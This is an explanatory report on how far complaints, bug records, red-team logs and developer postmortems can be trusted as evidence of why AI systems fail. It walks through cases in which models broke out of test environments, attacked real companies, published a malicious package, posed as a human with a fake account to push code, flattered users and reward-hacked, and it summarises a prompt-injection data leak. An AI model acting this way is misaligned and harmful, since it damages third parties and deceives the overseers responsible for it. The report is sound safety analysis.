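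Anthropic's postmortem left out some complaints. Users on Reddit said that Claude Code was passing more work than they expected to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that they could see this only by turning on detailed logging. Another user reported that the word limits were still in the instructions after Anthropic said it had removed them. If so, Anthropic's end date for that fault is wrong. The same user wrote a script to counteract the instructions and got better results. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the script targeted five problems at once.

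If an explainer blamed the delegation to Haiku, the postmortem would neither confirm nor contradict it. Anthropic lists three other causes but did not answer the complaint about delegation, so the question is still open and the scorer should leave it out rather than mark the explanation wrong.

InfoQ also quotes a user who said that people notice a drop in quality when they work with Claude directly, but that in an automated pipeline nothing may look wrong until three tasks later. As companies leave agents to work alone for longer, fewer people will be watching when a fault occurs, and the first person to notice a problem may see only its consequences.

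### Why users get the cause wrong

In 2025, users were right that Claude had got worse but, if Anthropic's account is correct, wrong to suspect throttling. In its September 9 update, Anthropic denied that it ever intentionally lowers quality because of demand or other factors. Willison (2025), a blogger who writes about language models, read this as a direct reply to accusations that the company was trying to save money. In 2026, the suspicion of a deliberate change was closer to the truth, since Anthropic had lowered the reasoning effort on purpose, though it says it did so to reduce waiting times.

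A more controlled example comes from Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*. They trained a model to detect whether people in photographs were wearing glasses, and it was right more than 99% of the time. They then showed some of its mistakes to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and asked why the model had failed. The 163 replies included guesses such as thin or rimless frames. For a second model, which wrote captions for images, they asked how the caption was wrong and collected 55 replies. A typical answer was that the dog had a frisbee, not a tennis ball. In this report's terms, they asked about the trigger for the glasses model and the symptom for the caption model.

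Cabrera and colleagues give two reasons to test the volunteers' answers about glasses before trusting them. First, the volunteers' reasons are subjective. People may blame clear frames when everyone in those photographs also wore their glasses low on the nose, and the low position might be what confused the model. Second, the volunteers saw only failures. The model may do just as well on clear frames as on dark ones, in which case clear frames don't explain the failures.

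The second problem is easy to put into numbers. By Bayes' rule, the failure rate for people with clear frames is

*P*(failure | clear) = *P*(clear | failure) × *P*(failure) / *P*(clear).

Suppose the model fails on 1% of photographs, and 40% of the failures involve clear frames. If 40% of all photographs show clear frames, the failure rate for clear frames is 1%, the same as for the other photographs. If only 5% show them, the rate is 8%, and the frames are worth investigating. Complaints give, at best, *P*(clear | failure). They can't provide the overall failure rate or the share of all photographs that show clear frames, because people don't report correct answers.

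Cabrera and colleagues therefore built a tool that lets developers check a suspicion in two ways. They can find more photographs of people with clear frames and see how often the model fails on them, or they can edit a photograph, for example by darkening the frames, and see whether the model's answer changes. The edit is a counterfactual test of the kind that CHIVE runs on prompts. Users' guesses are worth collecting because they help developers choose which tests to run, but developers need the tests to find out whether a guess is right.

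A complaint can show that a failure happened, roughly when, and what it looked like. If an explainer denies a symptom that hundreds of users describe, the explainer is probably wrong. But a scorer should not penalize an explainer for disagreeing with those users about the cause.

### What bug trackers leave out

Researchers have checked the bug databases of ordinary software in some detail and found them less reliable than one might expect, given that the people who handle bug reports can read the code.

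A report labelled as a bug may not describe one. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) examined 7,401 resolved reports from five open-source projects. One of them classified every report by the work developers had done to resolve it, and another independently checked the 3,093 that seemed to have the wrong label. This took 725 hours. Of the reports labelled as bugs, 33.8% were something else, such as requests for new features or problems with the documentation. For example, a user of the web server Tomcat complained that the program ignored a setting, and the developers resolved the report by correcting the spelling of the setting's name in the manual.

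Mistakes like this carry over into research that uses the labels. Software engineers often treat a file as defective if someone changed it in response to a bug report. On average, 39% of the files marked as defective under the original labels had never had a bug.

Herzig and colleagues suspect that reports are mislabelled mainly because the person reporting the problem chooses the label. That person often starts with "bug" as the default and tends to regard anything unexpected as a bug. The developer who later finds the cause knows better, but has little reason to correct the label on a closed report. Herzig and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers might draw the line between a bug and a missing feature elsewhere. The same difficulty arises with Claude Code's lower effort setting, which Anthropic introduced as an improvement but users experienced as a fault. An explainer would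 be right to describe it as a deliberate change, although recording it as a bug would not be exactly wrong.

When developers fix a bug, they are supposed to mention its number in the note that accompanies the code change. If they do, the change shows where the bug was, which is about as close as a bug database comes to recording an origin. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009) searched for these numbers in several large open-source projects. Developers had linked 55% of fixed bugs to a change in Netbeans, 31% in Eclipse and just 8% in OpenOffice.

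Missing links would matter less if they were missing at random. Bird and colleagues express this as a condition on the features of a bug, such as its severity or the experience of the person who fixed it:

*p*(features | linked) = *p*(features | fixed).

The linked bugs were not representative of fixed bugs in general. In the Apache web server, links covered 63% of minor bugs but only 15% of "blockers", the bugs that stop people from working. The researchers had expected developers to take more care with serious bugs and link them more often. Links also favored less serious bugs in Gnome and in the researchers' own Eclipse data, but not in an older Eclipse dataset or a smaller project, AspectJ. Linked bugs in Eclipse also tended to be closed by more experienced people, typically someone with 457 earlier fixes, compared with 188 for fixed bugs in general.

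An evaluator building an answer key from incident records would naturally keep the cases where somebody has traced the failure to a specific change. If records of AI failures are anything like these, the answer key could end up containing mostly minor faults that careful people had documented, and the evaluator would learn little about how well an explainer handles serious ones.

The third study, Aranda and Venolia's *The Secret Life of Bugs* (2009), reconstructed the histories of ten recently closed bugs at Microsoft by reading the emails and documents and interviewing 26 of the people involved. The database entries were wrong or misleading in seven of the ten cases and incomplete in all of them. For one bug that a customer had reported, the entry alone gave 17 events, while the full history had 220.

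Some of the missing information would matter a great deal when judging an explanation. In two cases, colleagues had ignored an early, correct diagnosis of the bug amid many emails. In another, a tester had filed a bug although she suspected a false alarm. Aranda and Venolia found that "why" questions were probably the hardest to answer without asking the participants.

They also surveyed Microsoft employees about the last bug they had helped to resolve. According to the 110 people who replied, the steps for reproducing the bug were missing, incomplete or inaccurate in 18% of the records, the root cause in 26%, and the action taken to fix it in 35%. Only 7.3% of those invited took part, so these percentages are rough. They may also be too low, since people who had misunderstood a bug would not know that the record was wrong.

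These studies are old, and they concern programs that are usually fixed by changing code. An AI failure may have no line of code to change. Cabrera and colleagues point out that a model does not produce a stack trace, the list of active functions that a conventional program can print when it crashes. The support engineer's guess about the refund assistant's lookup tool was reasonable but wrong. A bug report written before anyone has found the cause records what its author suspected, so a scorer should treat its "cause" field as a guess.

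### Red-team logs

A red team's log avoids several of these problems. The testers are looking for failures, so they are likely to notice one, and they usually save exactly what they sent and what came back. That record makes it possible to repeat the test or change one part of the input, which ordinary complaints seldom allow. When Anthropic thanked its users in April 2026, it singled out those who had used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

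Such a log is limited because the testers chose what to look for. In the refund case, the assistant paid 17 of the 20 false claims that included the supervisor sentence and one of the 20 that didn't. The claims were otherwise identical, so the comparison is sound. But the overall rate of 18 payments in 40 attempts doesn't show how often the assistant pays false claims in ordinary use, because the testers mentioned a supervisor in half their claims and real customers don't.

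Someone reading the log could also misjudge what caused most of the losses. If the marketplace received 1,010 false claims in March and only 10 of them mentioned a supervisor, then at the red team's rates the assistant would pay eight or nine of those 10 and about 50 of the other 1,000. Mentioning a supervisor makes a payment 17 times as likely, but most of the bad payments would go to claims that didn't mention one. The figure of 50 is very uncertain because it is based on one payment in 20 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 0.1% to 25%.

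An explainer can use the log to work out why the assistant paid a particular false claim if that claim mentioned a supervisor. Otherwise, the log is of little use, even though it is a careful record of the same system.

The same caution applies to *Agents of Chaos*, in which twenty researchers found ten vulnerabilities. The findings show that these failures are possible, but they don't rule out others or show which of the ten a typical user would be most likely to meet. A team focused on fraud, for example, will probably not discover that the assistant is rude to people who write in Welsh.

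The exact inputs are also useful only to people who can get them. In 2025, security researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's files and messages, reveal confidential information. Ezell and colleagues tried to explain this failure, known as EchoLeak, from public information. They could tell that Copilot's filters had blocked neither the email nor the reply, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as someone else's and followed them anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the details of Microsoft's defences, all of which the public advisories left out.

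### Public databases and reporting duties

Public databases make incident records easy to find, but they add another filter. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draw their cases from news articles, so a failure generally has to interest a journalist before it can appear. Journalists are likely to cover a chatbot that insults people, but very unlikely to cover a coding agent that becomes slightly more forgetful after an hour's break unless thousands of its users complain.

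News reports also tend to lack the evidence that would identify a cause. Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of missing information: logs of what the system did, details of how it was built, and details of the tools it was using. The AI Incident Database classifies the technical causes of some incidents. It attributed one chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", a broad label for skewed data. With more information, investigators might have been able to tell whether, for example, the bias came from the developer's instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

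Broad labels can also hide differences between failures. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one triggered by unexpected braking and the other by the vehicle misidentifying a stop sign. A coarse classification could record the same harm and technical cause for both. An explainer that attributed both to "distribution shift", meaning that the road differed from the training data, would then be scored as fully correct without having distinguished between them.

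Even when a developer is willing to investigate, it may have deleted the evidence. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. Under a 30-day limit, a conversation from the first day of the routing fault would have been deleted by September 4, 2025, almost two weeks before the postmortem. The postmortem on the lower effort setting in 2026 came 50 days after the first affected sessions. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period when an incident needs investigating, and store logs for longer where a failure could do serious harm, such as when an agent handles people's money.

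Reporting duties could fill some of these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents. The third draft of the accompanying code of practice, from 2025, also called for the chain of events that led to an incident and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues observed at the time that the EU had not explained how companies should do this analysis or what information they should base it on. Without such guidance, two companies could report different root causes for the same kind of failure, one naming a sentence in a prompt and the other a fault in the training data.

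A duty to report serious incidents also doesn't cover less serious failures. The OECD defines an AI incident by its harm, such as injury, property damage, disruption of critical infrastructure or violations of people's rights. Months of mediocre code would probably not qualify. Anthropic published detailed accounts of both Claude episodes anyway, though in the first, as quoted by Willison, it said that it doesn't typically share this much technical detail about its infrastructure.

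## How reliable is a developer's postmortem about the cause?

Complaints and bug reports are poor evidence of what caused a failure, so an answer key for causes would have to come mostly from developers' postmortems. Developers have the logs, the code and the training data, but they can still get the cause wrong. In 2026, Anthropic explained three serious incidents and withdrew a central part of the explanation 41 days later.

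### Anthropic's first account

Anthropic tests a model's hacking ability before releasing it. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find hidden text, the "flag". In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model that could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. The prompts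 had told all three models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected.

Anthropic said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they reached were simulations. It gave this as its reason for treating the incidents as mainly operational rather than as alignment failures, in which the model itself doesn't behave as its developers intend.

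Some facts in the same report fit this explanation badly. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

By August 31, Anthropic had partly changed its explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, as well as poor operational security. But it still listed as an open question how far the models had realized they were on the real internet.

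On September 9, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation. It now attributed the models' behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which they read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

### What changed Anthropic's mind

Some of the new evidence came from reading the transcripts more closely. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding conversation. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified the systems as real after only 1% of its actions.

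This comparison probably overstates the bias. The original model had a legitimate reason to expect a simulation, because its prompt stated that it had no internet access. Nobody had asked it to judge each output, either. The internal research model is a fairer comparison, since it spent part of its run trying to work out whether the internet was real. It read 31% of the evidence from that period as a sign of a real system, while a fresh copy read 66% that way.

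Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the malicious package, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero by the time it published the package, around action 1,400. Over that period, Mythos 5 had put more work into the plan but had not found better evidence that it was in a simulation.

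In the most informative experiments, Anthropic tested the July explanation by editing a transcript up to a chosen point and rerunning the model from there. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, signs that the internet was real should have made it attack less. Anthropic added signs like this, including genuine certificate details, just before the model committed to its plan. Mythos 5 then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it acted outside its sandbox (the isolated test environment) about as often as before.

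A more explicit edit did change the model's behavior. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it searched for a simulated way to upload it. The model's belief about whether the host was real therefore mattered, but only when the evidence left no room for doubt, since Mythos 5 was willing to attack a system that it thought might be real.

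The other two models responded to different edits. The table gives the share of reruns in which each model did what the table describes.

| Model | Edit to the transcript | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | About 45% acted outside the sandbox | About 45% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its reasoning that the environment is real | 14% stopped (with a neutral statement) | 100% stopped |
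| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target is an established business | About 69% engaged the target | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | About 69% engaged the target | About 23% |

The July explanation fits the internal research model best and Opus 4.7 worst. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated an attack on it as permitted, so a warning about permission was what deterred it. Anthropic gave one explanation for all three models, but their behavior requires at least two.

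The reruns also weakened a hopeful conclusion from July. Anthropic had noted that its most recent model, the internal one, stopped once it realised its target was real. When Anthropic reran the unedited transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original result may have been luck.

These experiments have limits. The edited transcripts still contain the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage more of it, and in longer reruns another Claude model had to invent the responses from the outside world. Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But the July mistake came from taking the chain of thought at face value. The reruns are more convincing on this point because they measure what the model does.

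The evidence from inside the models was the weakest. For Mythos 5, Anthropic looked at 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. For 44 of them, the natural-language autoencoder produced text suggesting that the environment was real. Anthropic called this inconclusive because the tool's output can be made up. The tool also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", which may just be an accurate description of what the model was writing.

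The report's claim that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts is therefore not independent of the autoencoder. Anthropic reports each method's results separately, so a scorer testing the autoencoder can exclude this claim and keep those based on reruns.

The September report added a fourth incident. The first search had relied on an AI agent and missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, which it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

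The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the exercise running. It then broke into a third party's system. It never called the environment simulated in its reasoning, though it usually treated the machines as part of the exercise. If Anthropic had found this case in July, it would have been harder to attribute all the incidents to a belief in a simulation.

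In August, a scorer using the July report would have marked an explainer right for saying that Mythos 5 sincerely thought PyPI was simulated. After September 9, that answer would have been incomplete at best. Blaming the open internet connection would have been right on both dates, because Anthropic still calls the misconfiguration the proximate cause. Engineers can look up a network setting, but they have to infer why a model acted as it did, and Anthropic had to withdraw its inference.

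### The search for an origin

Anthropic also looked for what in training had produced the biased reasoning, and found no single root cause. One possibility was that reinforcement learning had rewarded it. Milder forms did appear in Mythos 5's training, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, but they fell from 3.4% of training episodes early in the run to 2.0% late in the run. If training had rewarded the habit, it would probably have become more common.

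A more promising lead was a type of training that Anthropic had left out of the released model. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on a few impossible tasks and was rewarded only for accepting that they were impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. Anthropic later went back to a point midway through training and continued with a larger set of impossible tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

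Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake, and thinks this probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. The experiment supports the claim that a larger set of these tasks reduces biased reasoning in simulated tests, but it doesn't show that the few early tasks would have prevented the PyPI attack. The two original versions also differed in that the released one had learned not to ask unnecessary questions.

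The August post included an experiment on another possible cause, reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed this. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. The experiment shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic says it doesn't consider reward hacking the only cause.

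### OpenAI's two accounts of sycophancy

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two explanations within a week.

The first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave only one cause, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison called the post "relatively thin".

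He was much happier with the second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good postmortem of a service outage. OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also admitted that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because users in a small trial liked it.

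The second account is more detailed and more cautious. OpenAI calls it an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Neither post reports an experiment that isolates which change caused the sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update and restored the older model, which is good evidence that something in the update was responsible, but this removed every change at once. OpenAI could have trained one version without the thumbs ratings, another without the memory change and so on, then compared how much each flattered its users. It had tested the changes separately before the release and found them beneficial, but its release process had no test for sycophancy, so those results probably couldn't show which change caused it.

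The changes may have interacted, so removing them one at a time might not have revealed the cause. If any two of the three were enough to cause the flattery, removing any one would leave the problem in place, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that none of them contributed. Testing every combination would take 2³ = 8 versions, since each change can be present or absent.

An explainer that blamed the thumbs ratings would agree with the second account and roughly with the first. This agreement would be weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems, because almost anyone who knew that OpenAI had started rewarding answers that users liked would guess that this had led to flattery. OpenAI's engineers may have reasoned the same way.

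### Hindsight

Researchers have studied the mistakes that accident investigators make. One is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975.

Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students read only the description. Others also read one of four possible outcomes, which Fischhoff presented as true whether or not it was. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

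In one group, students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events and groups of students. Knowing an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The students also rated each fact's relevance on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who didn't know the outcome gave it 4.28, and those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points.

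These exact figures deserve some caution. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. Hindsight bias itself has much broader support. Roese and Vohs's *Hindsight bias* (2012) counts more than 800 papers on it, in areas as different as labour disputes and medical diagnosis.

OpenAI's second account shows how hindsight could affect a postmortem. OpenAI wrote afterward that its testers' doubts had been "hinting at something important". Before the release, it had good test results, along with a vague feeling among testers that the model was off and some concern about its tone. The vague feeling looked like a warning once people knew about the flattery. It may have been one, but testers may have felt the same way about harmless updates, and OpenAI doesn't say how often they did.

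Anthropic's September report carries a similar risk of hindsight bias, because its investigators already knew that the internet was real when they judged how obvious the signs had been. Showing the outputs to fresh copies of the model was a sensible precaution, since nobody had told them the answer. Engineers can also guard against hindsight by writing down possible causes, and how likely each one seems, before seeing an experiment's results.

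*I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight bias in written texts, found that distortions in a text reflect its author's bias and can increase the reader's. A scorer who works from a confident postmortem may therefore think the cause was easier to find than it was, and judge an explainer too harshly for missing it.

### Finding what one looks for

Investigators also begin with assumptions about how accidents happen. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight treated an accident as the end of a chain of events, sometimes a complicated one, and they generally directed attention to people, technology, organisation and information. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that the causes investigators find reflect such assumptions, and that each cause then tends to become a specific problem to fix.

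A security team, a training team and a product team could all investigate the same incident honestly and each find a cause in its own field. A similar difference in focus may have contributed to the change in Anthropic's account. The July report was mainly about how models had reached real systems from a test environment, and it identified an operational failure. The September report, which Anthropic called an alignment assessment, identified alignment failures. The reruns show that the second account was more than a change of perspective, but Anthropic was also asking a different question.

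An investigator also has to decide when to stop looking for causes. In the refund case, the company blamed a fault in the export of old support chats. It could have gone on to ask why nobody had checked a sample of the training data, or why the assistant could send money without a person's approval. Correcting any of these might have prevented the payment for the lamp. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, describe such stopping points as arbitrary and argue that investigators' assumptions therefore strongly influence which causes they emphasise.

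Investigators can be tempted to stop at a cause that is easy to fix. Engineers can correct an export script in an afternoon, whereas requiring approval for refunds would cost money every day. Hospital investigations often stop at human error without looking for what caused it, according to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*. The equivalent for AI would be to stop at the finding that the model reasoned badly. "Biased reasoning", for example, describes what Mythos 5 did but not why, so Anthropic's search through the training data was worth the effort even though it found no single answer.

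### The trouble with "the" root cause

Hospitals took root-cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) argue in *The problem with root cause analysis* that the name does harm because it suggests that an accident can be traced back to one cause, or a few. Investigators then tend to write a simple story and leave out how several conditions combined.

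Their main example is a cataract operation in which the surgeon implanted the wrong lens. The hospital's investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room, one of them brought by an assistant, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a new protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, and added training, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, which this time the surgeon had chosen.

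The first investigation correctly found that there were two lenses and that the check failed. But the second accident happened even though the assistant no longer had a part in choosing the lens, so the first explanation had missed something that mattered. The remedies were also typical. A study by Kellogg and colleagues, summarised in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, found that hospital investigations most often led to training and policy reminders, and rarely to a redesigned process.

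Peerally and colleagues argue from earlier research, not new measurements, and they still think root-cause analysis has promise. But their criticism applies well to AI. The PyPI attack required an open connection, a prompt that wrongly ruled out internet access, a model prone to taking risks, and nobody watching the run. An answer key that lists only one of these causes would mark an explainer wrong for naming any of the others.

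### Who benefits from the explanation?

A postmortem can hurt the company that publishes it, because customers, regulators and lawyers for the people the company harmed can read it. A configuration error is less damaging to admit than a flaw in the product, because the company can fix it quickly and may share the blame with a supplier. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as mainly operational when listing how they differed from OpenAI's. It may have sincerely believed this, but it was also more flattering than blaming the product.

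Peerally and colleagues describe the same pressure in hospitals, where investigators usually work for the organisation that had the accident. They may stop at a "cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out problems the organisation feels unable to solve. Deadlines add to the pressure, since hospital investigators get 60 days in Britain and 45 in the United States. Anthropic published its July account one week after it began reviewing transcripts, and later wrote that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had limited the analysis.

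Developers' accounts still deserve to be taken seriously. No outsider could have searched 481 million transcripts or retrained Mythos 5 from a point midway through its training. Developers also sometimes publish conclusions that hurt them. Anthropic replaced a comfortable explanation with one that blamed its own model, and OpenAI admitted that it had given a popular trial more weight than its testers' doubts. Such admissions are more credible because inventing them would not make a developer look good, though Anthropic knew by then that METR would examine the same transcripts.

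A wrong diagnosis also hurts the developer if the failure comes back, so developers have a strong incentive to find the real cause when the repair depends on the explanation. If the marketplace blames its order-lookup tool and repairs that, the assistant will go on paying false claims, and the company will soon know it was wrong.

But many repairs work whatever the cause. OpenAI restored the old model, which would have ended the flattery whether the thumbs ratings, the memory change or both were responsible. Sealing a test environment keeps a model off the internet whether it is reckless or confused. In such cases the company can be wrong about the cause and never find out. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model's conduct there suggested that closing the accidental connection would not be enough.

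### Signs that a stated cause is right

Postmortems vary widely in how well they support their conclusions, and a scorer can check this before using one. The best evidence is a test in which engineers reproduced the failure by introducing the supposed cause and keeping everything else the same. For the refund assistant, that would mean retraining it on corrected chats and comparing the two versions. Anthropic's reruns come close to such a test for the triggers of its incidents. OpenAI reports nothing comparable for the separate changes to GPT-4o.

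It is also a good sign if the failure ended when engineers removed the cause, provided that they removed nothing else at the same time. For rare failures, they also need to wait long enough. If a failure affects a fraction *q* of sessions, and sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions after a useless repair is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a failure occurs in one session out of 100, a useless repair still has a 37% chance of being followed by 100 clean sessions. It takes about 300 clean sessions to bring that chance below 5%. Similarly, a hospital that implants the wrong lens once in several thousand operations can't learn much about whether a fix worked from one year without that error.

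The timing should also fit, with the failure rarer or milder where the supposed cause was absent. Dates can't separate the effects of changes that arrived together in GPT-4o, or of Claude Code's overlapping faults, but they do help test Anthropic's suggestion that leaving out the impossible tasks made Mythos 5 worse. Several older Claude models, including Opus 4.6, scored higher for biased reasoning than Mythos 5. Anthropic had already trained those models, so its decision about Mythos 5 can't have caused their biased reasoning. At most, the decision explains why Mythos 5 did worse than the models released around it.

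## Do separate investigators of the same AI failure agree?

We can also check a stated cause against another investigation of the same failure. If two careful investigations name incompatible causes, at least one is wrong and would be a poor standard for judging explanations. Agreement between them is stronger evidence when the investigators relied less on each other.

Two failures in July 2026 had more than one group of investigators. In one, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In the other, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

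### The attack on a software project

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise in a simulated network, according to its *Incident Report*, published on August 4. AISI had left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour and began reading the logs.

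One investigation found 19 actions, in 10 runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine runs out of 43. The figures agree, because Anthropic counted only the runs of its own model, Mythos 5, but a careless scorer could mark an explainer wrong for giving either figure.

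Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the worst run. The instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route into the network. Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods and failed. It then found that a machine in the exercise contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and planned to plant malicious code for the machine to download in a project there, run by developers unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 proposed the change and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human. When another developer warned them about its code, it set up a second account to vouch for the change. The maintainers never accepted the change, and the model was still pressing them when it ran out of tokens.

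In its August report, AISI attributed the behaviour to the model's persistence, the difficulty of the task, open internet access, and the lack of monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The model had no instruction against deceiving people, because AISI had not thought one necessary. The faulty instructions probably made the behaviour worse, but AISI did not think they fully explained it, since the model also acted this way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI left open whether the model had understood that its targets were real.

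On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published a longer analysis that tried to answer this question.

### AISI's reruns

An agent on a long task eventually fills its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Software then replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. The attack on the GitHub project lasted through nine of these cycles, according to an Anthropic diagram in Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026).

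In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's researchers used these summaries to run a counterfactual test. They took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while Claude Opus 5 simulated the outside world's responses. The researchers ran this 25 times with no additions, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16. They also asked Mythos 5 direct questions, such as whether the attack would harm a real person.

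After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was outside the scope of the test, but it attacked as often as before. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. If the true rate were below 89%, this would happen less than 5% of the time.

The researchers then added a section explicitly ordering the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%. The order therefore worked most of the time, unlike the facts about the maintainer, which had not worked at all. AISI notes that such an order would normally appear in the prompt rather than in a summary, so the attack rate may be different with ordinary instructions.

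These results count against the simplest explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. If that were the only reason, the model should have attacked less as it became more willing to say the maintainer was real. However, a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what it assumes during the task. The wording of the question also matters. When AISI asked whether the attack would harm real people, six of seven models often attacked despite answering yes. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, it found a clear mismatch between answers and behavior in three.

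The summaries might have contributed to the original attack. The one from the real run contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which AISI replaced with neutral ones before starting its experiments. So in the real run, Mythos 5 had been reading its own mistake as if it were an established fact. The reruns began after it had planned the attack, so they show that it would continue without those words, but not whether it would have planned the attack without them.

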